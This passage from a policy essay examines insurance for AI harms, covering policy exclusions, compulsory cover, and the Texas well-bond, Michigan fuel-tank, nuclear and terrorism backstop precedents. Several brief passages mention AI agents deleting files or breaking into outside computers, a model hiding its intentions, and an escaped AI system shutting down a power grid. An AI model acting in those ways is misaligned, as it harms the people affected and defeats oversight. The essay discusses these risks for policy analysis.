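Many people in insurance see the exclusions as a normal stage in creating a new kind of policy. Cyber insurance began in the late 1990s with narrow policies and low limits. Over the next two decades, insurers excluded digital losses from general policies while specialists sold separate cover. The breaches at Target, Sony Pictures, Anthem and Equifax between 2013 and 2017 gave insurers losses to learn from. In July 2019 Lloyd's told its underwriters to state whether each policy covered or excluded cyber losses, a requirement phased in from January 2020.

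Exclusions can help a market develop because separate AI cover is hard to sell when general policies don't mention AI. A company won't pay $50,000 for AI insurance if it thinks its general policy already includes it. Once the company knows it isn't covered, it has a reason to buy insurance, and the insurer can set aside the premium for losses. More than 90% of the 600 corporate insurance buyers in a Geneva Association survey wanted cover for generative AI, and over two-thirds would pay at least 10% more for it. An increase of about that size may be enough for ordinary losses, but not for correlated ones, which raised the premium tenfold in the earlier example.

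Abraham and Sharkey expect the AI insurance market to develop much as cyber insurance did and think worries about whether insurers can cover AI will prove exaggerated. Allen agrees that a market is forming but thinks it may take far too long, since cyber insurance took about 20 years. He also argues that AI losses are more correlated than cyber losses, because a cyber breach at one company doesn't automatically spread to every other company with the same software. The contrast is weaker than he suggests, since the NotPetya malware spread through companies around the world in 2017 and Allen cites the CrowdStrike failure as the pattern insurers fear.

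The cyber insurance market, though mature, supports only part of the optimistic view. Cyber policies commonly exclude war and failures of infrastructure such as the power grid, and since 2023 Lloyd's has required its underwriters to exclude certain government-backed attacks. Insurers learned to price stolen records and ransomware by excluding some of the worst losses. If AI insurance develops the same way, a shop will be able to insure its chatbot at a reasonable price, but a developer still won't be able to buy much cover for an attack on the grid.

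Allen worries mainly that the lack of cover will slow the adoption of AI. He writes that many companies will treat an activity they can't insure as almost prohibited. But his evidence suggests that they often use AI anyway. Large customers told him, or others he cites, that they accept terms from model developers that they would refuse from any other supplier, because otherwise they couldn't use the best AI. The more serious possibility for public safety is that companies keep using AI without insurance, leaving accident victims with less money to claim.

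### Allen's four proposals

Allen would have the government help the market develop without taking it over:

1. Collect data on AI incidents. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would run a voluntary, anonymous database modeled on the one to which American pilots report near accidents. A separate law would require reports of severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure.
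2. Review the exclusions. State insurance commissioners and federal officials would recommend how broad exclusions should be, map which losses American businesses can't insure, and set a deadline for insurers to say whether each type of policy covers AI.
3. Prepare a federal backstop. A developer or insurer would pay the first part of a catastrophic loss, an industry fund would pay the next, and the government would pay only above that. Congress would define in advance which AI disasters qualified.
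4. License independent verifiers. These bodies would test AI systems against measurable standards, and passing would bring legal benefits. Connecticut plans to license up to five in a trial from July 2027, and a draft bill in Congress would make large developers hire one every six months.

The database has the widest support, including from Schwarcz and Wolff. It would help insurers estimate how often agents delete files or chatbots give harmful advice. But Allen would protect the mandatory reports from discovery, the process by which claimants obtain a defendant's documents. That would encourage honest reporting but make it harder for victims to prove their cases, which could weaken the liability that makes companies buy insurance. Congress could reduce this problem by protecting only the reports and leaving the underlying logs available to claimants.

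Setting a deadline for insurers to say whether they cover AI risks would cost little and would show how much AI cover exists. In the short run, it might also lead insurers to add more exclusions. Allen accepts that this happened with cyber insurance. Victims of some accidents would then be worse off until separate AI policies became common.

Allen's case for verifiers deserves some caution because Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the idea, funded his paper. He answers Weil's comparison of verifiers to credit-rating agencies by pointing out that verifiers would need a public license, and that Connecticut's new law and a bill in Ohio bar their staff from owning shares in the companies they check. An insurer relying on a verifier would also have its own money at risk. Even with these safeguards, a developer could choose the most lenient licensed verifier, and verifiers would still lack a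 reliable safety test for frontier models.

Better data and testing would mainly help insurers price accidents that happen often enough to track. They could also raise the amount insurers will risk on a frontier developer, perhaps from hundreds of millions of dollars to several billion. Only the backstop would pay for losses beyond what private insurers could cover. Allen would introduce it last because he thinks Congress needs better data on losses to set its terms responsibly.

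## Would compulsory insurance make AI developers safer?

Frontier developers carry little insurance against catastrophes, partly because no law requires it. Weil would require a developer to hold more cover as its models become more dangerous. Legislators might demand a $100 million policy for a model that can break into poorly defended computers, and $10 billion for one that can give expert help with a virus. A developer could instead post a bond, which the state can claim if the developer doesn't meet its obligations. The bond can be money or a financial company's promise to pay. Nearly all American states already require drivers to insure against the harm they do to others, and employers to insure against injuries to their workers.

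### What compulsory cover changes

Take the $3 billion developer again, under strict liability. A $50 million precaution would cut its yearly chance of a $10 billion accident from 2% to 1%, but without insurance the developer has only $3 billion to lose. The table shows how much the precaution would save it each year under different rules, leaving out the insurer's expenses and profit:

| Rule | Yearly saving from the precaution |
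|---|---|
| No insurance | $30 million |
| $10 billion policy, with a price based on the developer's own risk | $100 million |
| $2 billion policy, with a price based on the developer's own risk | $50 million |
| $10 billion policy, at the same price for every developer | Nothing |
| $10 billion policy, with a price based on the developer's own risk, but victims can recover only a fifth of the harm | $20 million |

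If a policy covers the full $10 billion and its premium reflects the developer's risk, the developer will act as if it could pay the whole amount itself. The law has to require the policy because the developer has little reason to insure losses it could escape through bankruptcy. But if the insurer charges every developer the same premium, the developer has less reason to be careful than it would with no insurance, because the policy also covers the $3 billion it would otherwise lose.

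The last row illustrates why Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, disagreed with a panel advising California that had suggested insurance alone could make companies bear the cost of the harm they do. An insurer pays only what its customer owes. If a gap in the law, a safe harbor or federal pre-emption shields the developer from liability, the insurer doesn't have to pay either, and the premium no longer reflects the danger. Compulsory insurance therefore wouldn't make a developer pay for a pandemic if the victims couldn't prove that it would not have happened without a chatbot.

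A bond can avoid part of this problem because it need not depend on a lawsuit. Texas, for example, can claim a driller's bond when the driller fails to seal an old well. A statute could similarly let the government take part of a developer's bond whenever one of the developer's AI agents broke into an outsider's computer. Legislators would have to define such events in advance, which is easier for a break-in than for a model's contribution to a terrorist attack.

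### How an insurer can lower the risk

*Outsourcing Regulation* (Ben-Shahar and Logue, 2012) makes the best-known argument that insurers can regulate safety better than governments. Insurers collect information about risk as part of their business and lose money when they misjudge it. Once an insurer has collected a year's premium, it gains from every covered loss the customer avoids. An insurer that discovers a cheap precaution can require it, charge less than its rivals and win their customers.

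Insurers can also offer a discount for a precaution and let customers decide whether it is worth the money, whereas a regulator usually has to either require it or not. The Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, a shorter version of the same article, gives the example of car insurers, which often take 20% off the premium for a hidden transmitter that helps find the car if it is stolen.

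An insurer has several ways to reduce risk, and some require much less knowledge than others:

| Method | Example | What the insurer would need to know about an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Pricing by risk | Employers with fewer injuries pay less | How far each precaution lowers the chance of each kind of accident |
| Conditions of cover | Cyber insurers require safer logins | That a precaution works, and whether the developer uses it |
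| Inspection | Pollution insurers send engineers to landfills | What a dangerous setup looks like from the inside |
| Research into losses | Car insurers fund crash tests | What caused past accidents across the industry |
| Refusing to insure | Insurers stopped selling affordable terrorism cover after September 11 | Only that the risk seems too high or too uncertain |
| Refusing a claim | A customer lied on its application | Whether the developer told the truth |

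Pricing requires the most knowledge. An insurer could make the $50 million precaution a condition of cover without knowing whether the precaution cut the risk to 1% or 1.5%, as long as the insurer was confident that it was worth having.

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are among the leading skeptics. Trout cites their point that an insurer may get little return from making a customer safer, because a rival can then offer that customer a lower premium without having paid to make it safer. They also regard deductibles as an absence of insurance rather than a form of regulation by insurers. A developer that must pay the first $100 million of any loss itself would be at least as careful about that money if it had no policy.

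Insurers therefore improve safety only if they make customers more careful than the same customers would be without insurance. Trout calls this added care a net regulatory effect. An insurer could not improve the safety of a company that could pay for all the harm it might do and judged the risk correctly. It could do more with companies that can't pay, underestimate rare disasters or are racing their competitors. Sharkey (2012) reviewed Ben-Shahar and Logue's article favorably in *Insurance as Safety Regulator*, but expected insurers' influence to vary a good deal between kinds of insurance and noted that some of the article's claims had not yet been tested empirically.

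### Texas oil wells

Texas provides some of the best evidence on companies that can't pay. If an oil company goes bankrupt without plugging its wells, the state has to plug them or leave them to leak. In June 2001 Texas passed a law requiring all oil and gas producers to post bonds. It took effect for each company when its yearly license came up for renewal, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had assigned the renewal months, so *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) could compare companies that already needed a bond with similar ones that didn't yet.

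Most of these companies were tiny. Four in five earned less than about $1.05 million a year. Insurers set premiums according to a company's ability to pay for environmental damage and its safety record, according to American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). The results below are from Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"*:

| Outcome | Change after the bond requirement |
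|---|---|
| Companies leaving the industry in the first year | About 16%, instead of 11% |
| Output of the smallest 80% of companies | 5% lower |
| Unplugged wells left behind by departing companies, per lease | 65% lower |
| Violations of water-protection rules | 25% lower |
| Blowouts per active drilling rig | 69% lower, or 51% lower relative to Louisiana |

The requirement affected the smallest companies most. In the first year, 28% of the smallest fifth left the industry, compared with 7% of the largest fifth. The companies with the worst environmental records were among those that left, and most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better records. Part of the improvement therefore came from careless companies leaving rather than improving. This would also be useful in AI if the companies that left were the dangerous ones.

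The fall in blowouts is the most relevant finding for AI because blowouts are rare and serious accidents, but it is also among the least certain. Boomhower couldn't reliably match blowouts to individual companies, so the figures cover the whole state, including large producers. The standard error of the comparison with Louisiana implies a 95% confidence interval for the fall of about 5% to 97%. Blowouts probably became less common, but the size of the fall is unclear.

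### Leaking fuel tanks in Michigan

Gas stations offer a test of whether the way an insurer sets its prices matters. Federal rules issued in 1988 required owners of underground fuel tanks to show they could pay for leaks, with at least $1 million of cover per accident. Several states set up funds that charged every station the same price, regardless of how likely its tanks were to leak. By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois rescued its fund with a higher gasoline tax. Michigan closed its fund and left station owners to buy private insurance, which cost less for stations with safer equipment.

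Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, followed individual stations over 14 years. After the change, the share of tanks that leaked in Michigan fell by more than 20% relative to neighboring states that kept their funds. Michigan avoided more than 3,000 leaks in eight years, which saved around $400 million at an average cleanup cost of $125,000 per leak. Owners had closed or replaced leak-prone tanks before they failed.

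Station owners had little choice about which system to join, so the result isn't due to careful owners picking private insurance. Michigan had also expected more trouble from its tanks than other states did. Some of the fall in reported leaks may reflect concealment, because a claim could raise a privately insured owner's premium. But failing to report a leak carries a federal penalty of $11,000 a day, so concealment is unlikely to explain the whole fall.

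The study compares insurance priced by risk with insurance at a flat price, so it doesn't show that stations were safer than they would have been without insurance. The insurers' job was also easier than insuring AI developers would be. Engineers knew that bare steel tanks corrode and that double-walled fiberglass tanks rarely leak. An insurer could look up which kind a station had and estimate its likely cost from thousands of past leaks.

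Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) argue in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* that insurance can work for small firms with underground storage tanks when government penalties don't. They reason that these firms can escape a fine by going bankrupt, and can ignore a safety rule if the agency rarely checks. Insurance has less of an advantage for frontier AI, which has so few developers that a government could easily inspect them.

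### What cyber insurers did

Cyber insurance covers a risk much more like AI, and it has done less for safety. Cyber insurers have poor data and undemanding rivals, as Schwarcz and Wolff describe. Unlike insurers of fuel tanks, they also face attackers who look for a new way in after a customer fixes the old one.

Cyber insurance has still been profitable. Trout reports that insurers' claims came to only 32% of premiums in 2017, when the NotPetya attack led to about $3 billion in insured losses. Claims rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, but the ratio has since returned to its earlier level. Insurers make part of their profit by excluding some of the worst attacks from coverage.

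Insurers can profit without improving security because they only have to set the average price correctly. Suppose 500 careful customers each have a 0.5% yearly chance of a $10 million loss, and 500 careless ones each have a 2% chance. If the insurer can't tell them apart, it charges everyone $125,000 a year, which exactly covers its expected claims. A careless customer that became careful would prevent $150,000 of expected losses a year but save nothing on its premium.

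The main success is multi-factor authentication, which Riedenstein credits insurers with making standard. It requires users to prove who they are in a second way, such as with a code from their phone, so a stolen password alone doesn't give access. Insurers could require it without calculating each customer's risk, because they could simply ask whether a customer used it and refuse cover if not. Trout adds that insurers can generally demand more when cover is scarce and expensive, because customers then have nowhere else to go.

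An insurer can check some AI precautions with yes-or-no questions. It could refuse to cover a developer that tests hacking agents on computers connected to the internet, lets an employee acting alone copy a model's weights, or doesn't keep logs of what its agents do. The rule about test computers might have prevented some of the break-ins of 2026. But an insurer can't use a yes-or-no question to find out whether a model is hiding its intentions.

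### Who would inspect an AI developer

The start-up AIUC already ties insurance to an audit against its own standard, AIUC-1, which deals with security, privacy and reliability, among other things. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist compare this approach to Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance in Philadelphia, which rewarded safer building. Dattani and Kvist founded AIUC, so they would profit if the approach works or if legislators believe it does.

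Linking the audit to a policy makes the auditor's certificate somewhat more credible, because whoever carries the risk loses money if a certified agent does harm, whereas an ordinary auditor is paid either way. But AIUC's policies pay $50 million at most, so its backers would lose no more in a $10 billion disaster than in a $50 million one. They have good reason to check whether an agent leaks customers' data, but much less reason to check whether the model behind it could help someone make a pathogen.

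Frontier developers would need that second kind of inspection, but most of the people qualified to do it work for those developers. Trout suggests that developers could lend engineers to the insurer, as nuclear operators do. Engineers would then inspect their employer's competitors. This might help safety, since competitors have little reason to be lenient, but developers would worry about their secrets.

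The inspectors would also need something to measure. They could check, for example, who has access to the weights and how quickly staff reported past incidents, and they could test the model's safeguards. If attackers used to get past the safeguards in 10% of attempts and now succeed in 1%, the safeguards have clearly improved. But to set a premium from this result, the insurer would also have to know how many people will try to cause harm with the model, how much it would help them and how likely they are to succeed.

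Without loss records, an insurer has to build its estimate from parts like these. If each of four parts could be off by a factor of three, the final figure could be 81 times too high or too low. Insurers do something similar for hurricanes, but the physics is well understood and they can check their estimates against many past storms.

Trout looked at how insurers have coped with other disasters for which data were scarce. Life insurers, which plan for epidemics, came through Covid fairly well. Property insurers lost heavily because they hadn't recognized that they might have to pay for businesses that closed. He concludes that insurers can price a danger reasonably well once they have recognized it, so he wants the law to require AI insurers to search for new threats. His conclusion is encouraging for insuring against cyberattacks and biological weapons, which are already widely discussed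 in the field. But an escaped AI system capable of a catastrophe may be harder to price because it would be new, whereas epidemics had killed people for centuries before life insurers priced them.

If an insurer can't tell careful developers from careless ones, it can still charge them according to how widely they deploy their models. Trout thinks this would help because competition makes developers deploy too much as well as take too little care. A developer that expected its premium to double when it doubled the number of agents it deployed would have some reason to expand more slowly, but still no reason to make each agent safer.

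### How high to set the minimum

The Texas law set the minimum bond too low. A company with 100 or more wells could post a $250,000 bond, or at most $2,500 per well, but plugging a well typically cost $20,000 to $40,000, according to Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift*. In 2015, bonds covered only a sixth of the state's cleanup costs (Pulitzer Center, 2021). The bond requirement reduced the number of abandoned wells when it took effect, but Texas now has a record backlog of more than 11,000, according to Insurance Journal's *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (2026).

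Companies have also passed on the obligation to plug wells by selling them. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that American companies often sell wells that bring in little revenue, and that the buyers tend to have lower revenue than the sellers. The wells produce about as much after the sale, but the new owners are less likely to plug them. A developer might likewise sell or license a risky model to a small company that needed less insurance. To prevent this, the required cover for a model would have to be the same whoever ran it.

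Trout compares two ways of designing a requirement for AI:

| | The design he expects to achieve little | The design he favors |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few frontier developers |
| Harms covered | A wide range, mostly small | Named catastrophes, such as attacks on infrastructure and biological weapons |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
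| Exclusions for catastrophes | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Insurers allowed | Any, including captives | Outside insurers with high financial ratings |

He expects the weaker design to produce an active market in which insurers sell small policies, exclude catastrophes and wait for claims before working out what to charge. An insurer selling a $2 billion policy would have so much to lose that it would have to study the risk first.

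Even the price of $2 billion of cover would give developers little reason to be safer, since lower premiums alone would justify the $50 million precaution only if the cover were about $5 billion. Insurers told Trout they might charge 6–10% of the limit for a policy of a few hundred million dollars. At those rates, a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, roughly a day's revenue for Anthropic. The premium wouldn't change such a company's plans. If the insurance made it safer, it would be because an outside inspector could threaten to withdraw the cover the company needs to operate.

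The policy would add little to victims' compensation either, since Anthropic had $131 billion of its own in October 2026. The minimum coverage would have to be in the hundreds of billions to increase what a company of that size could pay, and insurers could not supply nearly that much. Compulsory insurance is best at making up for a lack of assets at smaller developers, which it is also most likely to drive out of the market.

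A high minimum level of cover can exclude small companies that are safe, because insurers add a large margin to premiums for unfamiliar risks. Shavell warned that minimum asset requirements can also exclude safe companies. Suppose a start-up expects to earn $30 million a year from a model that does $5 million of expected harm. If the insurer is unsure of the harm figure and charges $40 million, the start-up closes, even though its model does more good than harm. Trout would limit the requirement to frontier developers, and would scale the cover to each developer's activity if smaller companies had to buy it too.

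Tying the minimum cover to dangerous capabilities would also discourage developers from testing for them properly. If a test showing that a model is skilled at virology raises the required cover from $100 million to $10 billion, the developer would rather skip the test or run it badly. Legislators could remove this incentive by requiring the higher amount for any large model until an independent evaluator has shown that it lacks the capability.

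### Captives and reluctant insurers

A developer allowed to use a captive, an insurer it owns, could meet the requirement by insuring itself. Trout would forbid this because a captive brings in no outside judgment to check its owner's overconfidence or haste. He also thinks the largest companies would all choose captives, leaving smaller companies unable to find cover.

Banning captives can weaken a large developer's incentive to prevent accidents, depending on how well the outside insurer matches premiums to risk. A developer that would pay for a $2 billion accident itself has a strong reason to prevent it. If the law makes the developer pass that loss to an insurer that charges everyone the same, it creates moral hazard that didn't exist before. Legislators could reduce the problem by letting a captive or a large deductible cover the first part of any loss and requiring outside cover above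 that.

Outside insurers may all refuse to sell the policy. Trout expects the market to fail if the minimum cover is much above $500 million. The requirement would then amount to a ban on frontier AI, imposed by insurers that nobody elected. Trout calls stopping AI development for lack of insurance "a pyrrhic victory". Someone who thinks the technology is extremely dangerous might welcome the result, and Weil wants a cautious insurer to have a say. But an insurer may refuse because it can't judge the risk, rather than because it has judged the risk too high. Allen complains that insurers already regulate AI mostly by withdrawing cover, when they could set standards that companies have to meet.

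Trout prefers a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If five developers owned one equally and each had a $2 billion policy, an accident that used up one developer's policy would cost each of the others $400 million. That would give every developer a reason it doesn't have now to object when a competitor released something reckless. Trout notes that mutuals account for nearly all the best-known cases of insurers improving safety.

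The developers that own a mutual insurer might also agree to hold one another to lax safety standards. Under negligence, courts judge a developer partly by what the rest of the industry does, so an insurer that covered every frontier developer could reduce its claims by keeping standards low across the industry. It might oppose better safeguards at one company because they would make the others look careless. Trout sees this as a reason to combine compulsory insurance with strict liability, under which the insurer pays for the harm whatever the industry's standards are.

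If the developers refused to cooperate, state regulators could make insurance companies share the risk through a joint underwriting association, which some states use to cover customers that ordinary insurers turn away. Trout would use the threat of an association to persuade developers to form a mutual, since he expects the association's premiums to be much higher. Insurers would have to cover a risk that they had declined to insure at any price. If regulators kept the premium below what the insurers thought the risk required, the insurers' shareholders or their home and car insurance customers would have to pay the difference.

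## Government backstops for losses too large to insure

A large enough disaster would cost more than any developer and its insurers could pay, however much insurance the law required. Victims would bear the rest unless taxpayers stepped in. A backstop is a government's promise, made in advance, to pay losses above a certain level. Congress used one to get nuclear power started in the 1950s and another to revive terrorism insurance after September 11. Most proposals for AI borrow from one or the other.

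### Who pays for a nuclear accident

In the 1950s, American electricity companies were reluctant to build nuclear reactors because an accident could expose them to enormous claims, and insurers could offer only $60 million of cover per reactor. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to buy that cover, committed the federal government to pay up to $500 million more, and capped total liability at $560 million. From 1975, operators also had to agree to pay into a shared pool after an accident. By 1982, the pool and private insurance together reached $560 million, and the government's commitment ended for large reactors.

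The amounts below come from Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025):

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The insurers of the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Shared pool | All operators, up to $158 million for each of 95 reactors | $15 billion |
| Surcharge | All operators, up to 5% more | About $0.8 billion |
| Above the $16.3 billion cap | Nobody, unless Congress votes the money | Not fixed |

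Operators pay nothing into the pool until an accident exhausts the first layer. They then pay at most $24.7 million a year per reactor, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. If damages exceed the cap, Congress has committed to consider further relief, but the Act doesn't name a source for the money.

The Act also makes it easier for victims to claim compensation. The operator's policy covers anyone who might share the blame, such as the reactor's designer or a maintenance company, so victims can claim directly from the operator, an arrangement lawyers call channeling. After a severe release of radiation, the operator must give up most of its legal defenses. Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021), in *The Price-Anderson Act*, a report prepared for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, explain that victims would have to prove only their injury, its cost and its link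 to the radioactive material. Many victims could still fail to prove that link, because a cancer caused by radiation usually looks like any other.

### Three Mile Island

The worst American nuclear accident was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurers opened a claims office within 24 hours and advanced living expenses to families who had left the area. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, they also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages and later settled a class action over economic losses. By the time the last lawsuit ended in 2003, insurers had paid $71 million, $42 million of it in compensation and the rest in expenses. The first layer of insurance covered all of it, and no accident since has needed the pool.

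Cleaning up the damaged reactor cost about $973 million, almost 14 times as much as the claims. An operator's main financial reason to avoid a meltdown may therefore be to protect its own plant, and the liability cap doesn't affect that loss. An AI developer has less of its own property at risk, because its data centers would be undamaged if its model helped someone make a virus.

### How insurers and operators watch the reactors

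A single group of companies, American Nuclear Insurers, sells all the liability cover in the first layer. The premium for a site with one reactor averages about $1.1 million a year, or 0.2% of the limit, far below the 6–10% that insurers suggested for AI. It depends mostly on the reactor's size and location, with an adjustment for its operating record. The insurers set aside about three-quarters of each premium for ten years, then refund part of it if claims across the industry have been low.

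Nuclear insurers also send specialist engineers to inspect the plants. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) expects AI insurers that face rare, enormous losses to behave similarly. If they pooled their capacity, as nuclear insurers do, none would have to worry that a rival would benefit from its safety research.

The shared pool gives operators a reason to watch one another, since a company with 20 reactors could owe $3.3 billion for another company's accident. After Three Mile Island, operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect plants and spread good practice. According to Trout, the institute once got a utility's chief executive fired by taking its ignored warnings to the company's board and the federal regulator.

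Fear that another accident would turn the public and regulators against every plant seems to explain this vigilance better than the pool does, since in 1979 an operator could owe the pool only $5 million per reactor. Trout mentions both pressures. Most utilities were also local monopolies at the time, so they lost little by sharing what they knew, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers.

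A shared pool also weakens a company's incentive to prevent accidents. The company that causes an accident contributes the same amount per reactor as every other company, so an operator with one reactor pays about a cent of each dollar of harm between $500 million and the cap.

### What the nuclear cap is worth

Critics call the cap a subsidy because operators don't pay for losses above it. The subsidy's value is the expected cost of those losses, and published estimates differ widely. In 1990 the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell inferred the chance of larger losses from insurers' prices for smaller ones, and valued the subsidy at about $22 million a year per reactor. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected the calculation in 1998 and got about $2.3 million. The Congressional Budget Office's 2008 estimate was about $600,000.

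A rough calculation from the accident models that Arceneaux and colleagues collected gives even lower figures. It multiplies the chance of the costliest accident modeled at each plant by the damage above today's cap:

| Reactor | Cost of the accident | Yearly chance | Expected cost above the cap, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermi 2, Michigan | $56.8 billion | 1 in 139,000 | $290,000 |
| Waterford 3, Louisiana | $29.7 billion | 1 in 530,000 | $25,000 |
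| Indian Point 2, New York | $42.2 billion | 1 in 1.5 million | $17,000 |
| Nine Mile Point 2, New York | $10.9 billion | 1 in 147,000 | $0 |

These figures leave out other severe accidents, and they rely on models supplied by the plants' operators. The 2011 disaster at Fukushima in Japan cost more than $200 billion when its costs are counted broadly. If an American reactor had a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of an accident of that size, the cap would be worth $1.8 million a year. The subsidy's value therefore depends mostly on the probability of an accident that has never happened in the United States. A similar estimate for AI would be even less certain, since engineers have no comparable models of how an AI catastrophe would unfold.

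Critics and supporters also disagree about whether the cap has made reactors less safe. In theory, it removes an operator's financial reason to reduce the worst accidents. Supporters answer that inspections and federal rules prevent such accidents instead, and that suppliers wouldn't have entered the industry without a limit. American commercial reactors have operated under the Act from the beginning, so researchers have no uncapped American plants to compare them with.

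### Terrorism insurance after September 11

When insurers excluded terrorism from commercial policies after September 11, construction projects stalled because lenders required the cover, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. The act requires insurers of commercial property and liability to offer terrorism cover, though customers don't have to buy it, and commits the federal government to help pay for the largest losses.

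The US terrorism insurance program pays only if the Treasury certifies an attack as terrorism and insured losses across the industry exceed $200 million in a year. Each insurer then pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the lines of business covered, and the government pays 80% of the losses above that. If an insurer with $1 billion of such premiums lost $700 million in an attack, it would pay the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $500 million, for a total of $300 million. The government would pay the other $400 million. Payments stop once total losses for the year reach $100 billion.

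Insurers pay nothing in advance for this protection. After most attacks, the Treasury would have to recover 140% of what it spent through a surcharge on commercial policies across the country. The owner of a warehouse in Nebraska would pay it along with the owner of a skyscraper in Manhattan, so the program does little to reward customers for avoiding or reducing the risk.

The program seems to have restored the supply of terrorism cover. The share of large companies with this cover rose from about a quarter in 2003 to around 60% within a few years, and it usually adds only a few percent to the cost of property insurance. When the program briefly lapsed at the end of 2014, exclusions that insurers had prepared took effect automatically, according to *Crapo Joins Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers to Introduce Legislation*, from Senator Crapo's office. Crapo was promoting an extension, but nuclear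 insurers similarly told Arceneaux and colleagues that without the program they would probably make all reactors share a single limit for terrorism, as they did between the attacks and the 2002 law.

The government has paid no claims because the Treasury has never certified an attack. It didn't certify the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013, whose insured losses were far below the program's threshold for payment. Claims are absent because large attacks on American property are rare, and their absence doesn't show that the government's promise is cheap.

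The program expires on December 31, 2027. In June 2026 the House voted 373–15 to extend it to 2034, and senators offered a companion bill as an amendment to the annual defense bill, according to the American Public Power Association. Congress has already renewed the program four times and has repeatedly extended Price-Anderson, most recently to 2065, so a temporary backstop for AI might well become permanent.

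The terrorism program would cover few AI disasters. If an AI agent escaped by itself and shut down a power grid, the losses wouldn't qualify, since no person would have meant to coerce the public. Hermann, in *The TRIA Challenge Revisited*, questions whether a program designed for physical attacks would work for cyberattacks, even deliberate ones. Officials would have to decide who was responsible for an attack and what the motive was before insurers knew whether they would be reimbursed.

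### Japan's utilities and American vaccines

Japan imposed unlimited liability on its nuclear operators but required them to have only about $1 billion available for victims. The Fukushima disaster cost far more than TEPCO, the plant's operator, could pay, so the government rescued the company on terms negotiated after the accident. The government set up a compensation body funded by contributions from nuclear utilities and bonds worth 5 trillion yen, about $60 billion at the time. In return, TEPCO agreed to cut its costs, accept no upper limit on compensation and cooperate with an outside review of its management.

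The American vaccine program addresses a different problem, that of proving what caused an injury. Since 1988, people who believe a childhood vaccine harmed them have had to claim from a federal fund before they can sue the maker. An official table lists injuries and how soon after vaccination each should appear. If an injury matches the table, the program presumes the vaccine caused it. The fund has paid more than $5 billion and is financed by a tax on each dose of 75 cents for every disease the vaccine prevents.

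A fund like the US vaccine injury program could pay victims of an AI-assisted attack who couldn't prove that a model had made the difference. The vaccine program uses an official table of injuries presumed to be caused by vaccines. An AI fund would need some equivalent, but victims of an engineered virus would have the same symptoms whether or not a chatbot had helped. The tax that finances the vaccine program is also the same for careful and careless manufacturers, so it raises money for victims but leaves safety to the regulators who approve vaccines.

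### Trout's proposals for AI

Trout would adapt the nuclear system for what he calls critical AI occurrences, events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The model's developer would be strictly liable for them, and no other company would be liable. The developer would have to carry insurance, and its liability would be capped.

If only the developer were liable, victims would not have to search through every company that had customized or deployed the model, and insurers would not have to cover the same accident under dozens of policies. Trout thinks the developer can usually prevent such accidents most cheaply, particularly as models become more autonomous. But a power company that connected an unsuitable agent to its controls would owe outsiders nothing, even if it could have prevented the accident by not connecting the agent.

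Trout defends the cap by arguing that a developer can't pay more than it owns, so a cap well above that amount doesn't really weaken its incentive to be careful. He suggests that a cap much above $200 billion would reduce how much AI companies do without making them more careful. That was reasonable in 2024, when $200 billion was far more than companies such as Anthropic were worth. Anthropic's owners now have far more than that to lose, so the cap would protect them from losses they could actually suffer, and by Trout's reasoning it should be much higher.

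*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a compulsory government program for risks that no insurer could cover. Every developer whose training run exceeded a certain size would pay a fee, and the government would take on the largest liabilities. The fee would reflect the expected harm, so a developer whose run carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster would pay $1 billion before starting. Weil's punitive damages are meant to cost developers the same expected amount, but they depend on a near miss, a willing claimant and a jury. Trout thinks a fee would give developers a much clearer signal, and that under Weil's scheme some might find it less risky to spend money on good lawyers than on safety.

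To estimate the risk, the government would survey experts every year, including the developers' own. Trout would pay them using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the respondents predicted. In simplified form, part of the score for an answer is

score = ln(share who gave the answer ÷ share whom respondents expected to give it)

If respondents expected 15% of the group to choose "1 in 1,000" and 30% did, that answer scores ln 2, or about 0.7. An answer chosen half as often as expected scores about −0.7. In theory, respondents do best by answering honestly if they expect most others to do the same. Developers would still gain from a lower fee, so Trout suggests excluding each company's estimate when setting that company's fee and ensuring that most respondents are independent.

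The method rewards experts for honesty but can't check whether they are right. If they share a mistaken view of the danger, they will all be paid for reporting it. The fee might also share a flaw that Trout finds in the old federal nuclear charges, which depended on a plant's power output, so an operator couldn't lower them by running the plant more carefully. Trout recommends basing the AI fee on the computing used in training, adjusted for more efficient methods. Unless the survey also covered each developer's precautions, the fee would discourage large training runs without giving developers a reason to make them safer.

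Trout would spend some of the revenue on safety research, which developers tend to underfund. Under a formula called quadratic financing, a project's total budget is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If three developers each gave $1 million, the government would add $6 million, for a total of $9 million. If one developer gave the whole $3 million, the government would add nothing. The government adds the most to projects that several developers find useful, though developers could exploit the formula by splitting one contribution among friendly companies.

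### A $5 billion, a $50 billion and a $5 trillion disaster

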